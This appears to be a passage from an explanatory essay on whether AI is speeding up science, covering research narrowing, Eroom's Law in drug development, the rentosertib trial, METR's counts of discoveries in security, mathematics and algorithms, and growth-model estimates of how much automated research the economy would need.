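The narrowing is small, and the comparison doesn't show that science as a whole covers fewer topics. Each batch contained the same number of papers, but scientists who use AI write three times as many, so they could cover more topics in total even if their papers are closer together. A better test would follow a field before and after a new tool arrived. Hill and Stein did this for AlphaFold2 and found that attention moved towards neglected proteins.

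The number of papers is also a poor measure of what scientists discover. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that output per author on a public preprint server had risen since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but mostly because each paper now has more authors. Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems. The number of papers had grown fastest in AI, so the largest effect of language models on open academic research so far may be an increase in research about language models.

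Competition could narrow research even if AI tools did not favour any topic. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci model firms that invent by combining existing ideas and choose how different those ideas should be. Combining ideas from distant fields, such as physics and finance, succeeds less often but brings a larger advance and more profit when it works. It also opens up more possibilities for rivals, who may replace the invention sooner.

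AI has two opposing effects in this model. It helps firms combine distant ideas, which encourages ambitious projects. But it helps their rivals too, so every invention earns money for a shorter time. If rivals became fast enough, a firm would do better with a quick, modest improvement than with an ambitious one that makes its own replacement easier to invent.

The growth rate of knowledge is the number of discoveries per year times the average advance from each. Ten discoveries a year that each add 1% give growth of about 10%. If more automation led firms to make fifteen discoveries a year that each added only 0.5%, growth would fall to about 7.5%.

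In the main simulation, firms choose more distant combinations until AI does about 80% of research tasks, and less distant ones after that. Knowledge still grows faster with every increase in automation, because the greater number of discoveries outweighs their smaller size. With a second set of assumptions, under which ambitious inventions help rivals much more, firms start choosing less distant combinations at about 25% automation, and growth starts to fall at about 70%. The three economists chose these values to illustrate the model, not from data, so the simulation shows that more automation could slow knowledge growth, not that it is likely to. This effect, like the one Aghion and colleagues describe, would matter less in publicly funded research, and the model suggests that longer patents could weaken it in industry.

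### Costly trials and rules

Drug research has become far less productive even though many of its tools have improved enormously. Between 1950 and 2010, DNA sequencing, chemical screening and computer-aided design appeared or became many times cheaper. Over the same period, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years, according to a 2012 paper by Jack Scannell and colleagues cited in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. At that rate, the number fell about a hundredfold over the six decades. Scannell and his colleagues named the trend Eroom's Law, after Moore's Law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

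US regulators approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010 and have approved roughly twice as many since. Spending rose far more, so the number of new drugs per dollar fell. That trend improved modestly after 2010, but Scannell notes that companies now develop more drugs for rare diseases, which can each help fewer patients.

Part of the decline comes from stricter standards. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors tried new compounds on patients in ways that would horrify people today but may have been very productive. Few people would want those methods back, and automation cannot restore them.

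Scannell thinks the tests that companies use to choose which compounds to try in people matter more. Tests in animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure predicted well what would work in patients, so they led to good drugs, which later became cheap generics. The diseases that still need good drugs are mostly ones without a laboratory test that predicts well. He argues that better predictions generally help more than testing tens or hundreds of times as many compounds.

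A statistical example shows why. Suppose compounds vary in how well they work in patients, and a laboratory score has a correlation of 0.4 with the real effect. If a company tests 100 compounds and picks the one with the best score, it will on average be 1.0 standard deviations better than a typical compound. With 10,000 compounds, the figure rises only to 1.5. If the company instead finds a test with a correlation of 0.8, the best of 100 compounds will be 2.0 standard deviations better. Doubling the correlation is worth more than searching a hundred times as widely. (The example assumes that scores and effects follow normal distributions.)

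Scannell therefore expected AI to bring only modest gains in the near term. AI helps most with chemistry, which rarely limits drug development, and the data on poorly understood diseases are too unreliable to train good models. Companies also have little reason to develop laboratory tests that would produce better data, because once a test has led to a successful drug, competitors can copy the approach without having paid for the test. Scannell wrote before today's models existed, so his view of what AI can do with poor data may be out of date, but his point about trials does not depend on how capable the models are.

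The most advanced AI-designed drug, rentosertib, is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), AI identified the protein that the drug acts on, and a generative model designed the molecule. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports in *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç, tarihte ilk kez onay öncesi* that the company made only 78 molecules and completed early discovery in 18 months. Companies usually need four to five years to find a compound ready for human trials.

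In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. That is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. Insilico Medicine (2026) gave the drug to the first patient in a larger trial in September. The company plans to enrol 320 patients and treat each for 52 weeks, and the lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of this trial if all goes well. AI may have cut two or three years from the discovery stage, but even instant discovery would not shorten the years of testing and approval that follow.

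AI could still make drugs much cheaper to develop by reducing how many fail. Suppose that taking a drug through human trials costs $100 million and one in ten succeeds, so each success costs $1 billion. If better predictions raised the success rate to one in five, the cost of each success would halve, even if trials took just as long. Rentosertib doesn't establish whether AI has raised the success rate, because it is only one drug and has not yet succeeded.

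### Where has discovery sped up?

There is little controlled evidence on how much AI speeds up discovery outside AI research. In the best-known study, MIT doctoral student Aidan Toner-Rodgers reported in 2024 that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials. Economists and journalists cited the paper widely, but in May 2025 MIT disavowed it and said that it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

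In August 2026, METR examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether the pace had changed from January 2026 onward. It counted discoveries by people and machines together, so it didn't have to decide who deserved credit for each. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The change is clearest in computer security. The table shows the number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers could exploit) in four widely used sets of software.

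| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026, up to | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Share in 2026 with credit to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 1% |

AI probably contributed more than the last column shows, since people don't always mention it. But the figures may exaggerate the gain in security, because serious vulnerabilities have generally increased less than minor ones. In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited rose by 10%, while the total rose by 45%. Exploitation often comes months or years later, however.

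METR considers an acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to a preprint server roughly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743, but nobody knows how valuable the additional papers are. Progress on famous open problems is a stricter test, and by August AI had helped settle three from the lists METR examined. One was the Jacobian conjecture, for which the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample in three or more dimensions.

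Three solutions are too few to establish a trend. Mathematicians had solved just under two problems a year from one of these lists, by Ben Green, and at least two more and half of another were solved in the first eight months of 2026. AI had solved none of the 78 computational geometry problems on another list. The longer list of problems by Paul Erdős shows a clearer rise in 2026, but the dates are unreliable, and the pace had already risen in 2024 for reasons METR can't explain. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem after this check, so the record for mathematics is probably stronger now.

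METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven measures of algorithmic progress. Stockfish, a leading chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, with no sign of a recent change. Gurobi, a program for planning and scheduling problems, got between 0.6% and 13% faster each year from 2022 to 2025, although programs of this kind once roughly doubled in speed every year. AI has set some records in competitions to train small neural networks as fast as possible, but the improvements were not unusually large.

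This result puzzled METR because other researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system improved on the best known solution to all five optimisation problems they tried, at very little cost. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities than on improving algorithms, that some problems suit language models better, or that AI companies keep their best algorithms secret. Secrecy could explain why public records of AI training methods look flat while Anthropic's own models improve faster, but it is less likely to explain the result for an open-source chess program.

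Automation also helps some fields more than others partly because the causes of their decline differ. Old software contains many flaws that nobody had looked for because expert time was expensive. Machine labour makes the search cheaper, and a program can often check quickly whether a suspected flaw is real. Experts have already spent decades improving the exponent for matrix multiplication and the speed of Gurobi, so cheaper searching brings smaller gains there.

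If this is right, the surge in vulnerabilities may not last. Once machines have searched the old code thoroughly, the rate of discovery will depend mainly on how fast programmers create new flaws. The records for 2026 don't show whether the surge is temporary or a lasting acceleration. They also don't show that research has become more productive, because nobody has measured how much more effort now goes into the search. Anthropic alone has offered up to $100 million worth of access to Mythos Preview for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

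### How much research would the whole economy need?

Machines could raise economic growth even if they did not replace scientists. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, start from the fact that equipment accumulates as the economy grows, while the number of scientists grows only with the population. If research comes to depend more on equipment, a larger part of its input can keep up with the economy. In the notation of the idea production function, long-run growth is:

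g_A = (κ + γ) · n / (β − κ)

Here n is population growth, γ (gamma) measures how strongly progress responds to more scientists, and κ (kappa) measures how strongly it responds to more equipment, including computers. If κ is 0, this is the ordinary steady-state formula. A higher κ raises growth in two ways, because equipment adds directly to research and faster growth then pays for more equipment.

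To estimate κ for research with AI, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 151 computer vision models from 2012 to 2021. They conclude that such research would spend about five times as large a share of its budget on equipment as US science and engineering does now. If all US research made this shift, productivity growth would be 1.7 to 2 times its average over the past 70 years.

That is a long extrapolation from two computer vision tasks. Chemists and doctors also need equipment that doesn't get cheaper as fast as computers do. The result is also sensitive to β. The table shows how much growth rises if equipment's share of research spending goes from 6% (the 2020 figure for US academic science and engineering) to 30%. The first column uses Besiroglu and colleagues' illustrative values. The second uses the β that, with these exponents, gives a return of one third, as Bloom and colleagues' data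 imply for the US economy.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists contribute as much as before | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |
| Scientists contribute less, by as much as equipment contributes more | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |

Growth rises in every case, but it nearly doubles only under the most favourable assumptions.

Machines that do the work of researchers could raise growth by more, but the economy's high β would make this expensive. Suppose the United States wanted to double its productivity growth from 1.5% to 3% a year and keep it there for 25 years, with λ at 1 and β at 3:

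1. Growth doubles at the start only if research labour doubles.
2. After 25 years of 3% growth, technology is 2.09 times as good as today. A given amount of research then brings only 1/2.09³, or about a ninth, of the percentage growth it brings now.
3. Research labour must therefore be about 2 × 9.2, or 18 times today's level.

Keeping growth at 1.5% would take only three times as much research labour as today. The extra research would make the economy's technology 44% better after 25 years than it would otherwise be. If the number of human researchers stayed the same, machines would have to do 17 times as much research as people.

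Machines might need less than 18 times today's research labour after 25 years, because that figure assumes a β of 3, which reflects the history of human researchers. If the burden of knowledge accounts for a little over a quarter of the past decline and machines avoid it entirely, β falls to about 2.2 and the requirement falls to about 10 times today's labour. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to β, and the other causes could affect machines more if a much larger workforce used up the easy discoveries sooner.

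Computing power may not be the main obstacle to an increase of this size. Chan and colleagues estimate about 20 million automated researchers for a single AI developer, twice the number of full-time human researchers in the world. But the increase has to cover all of research, including trials, field tests and laboratory work. If tasks combine in fixed proportions, machines would have to take over at least 95% of the work to achieve the 18-fold increase with the same number of people. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, the minimum would be 77%.
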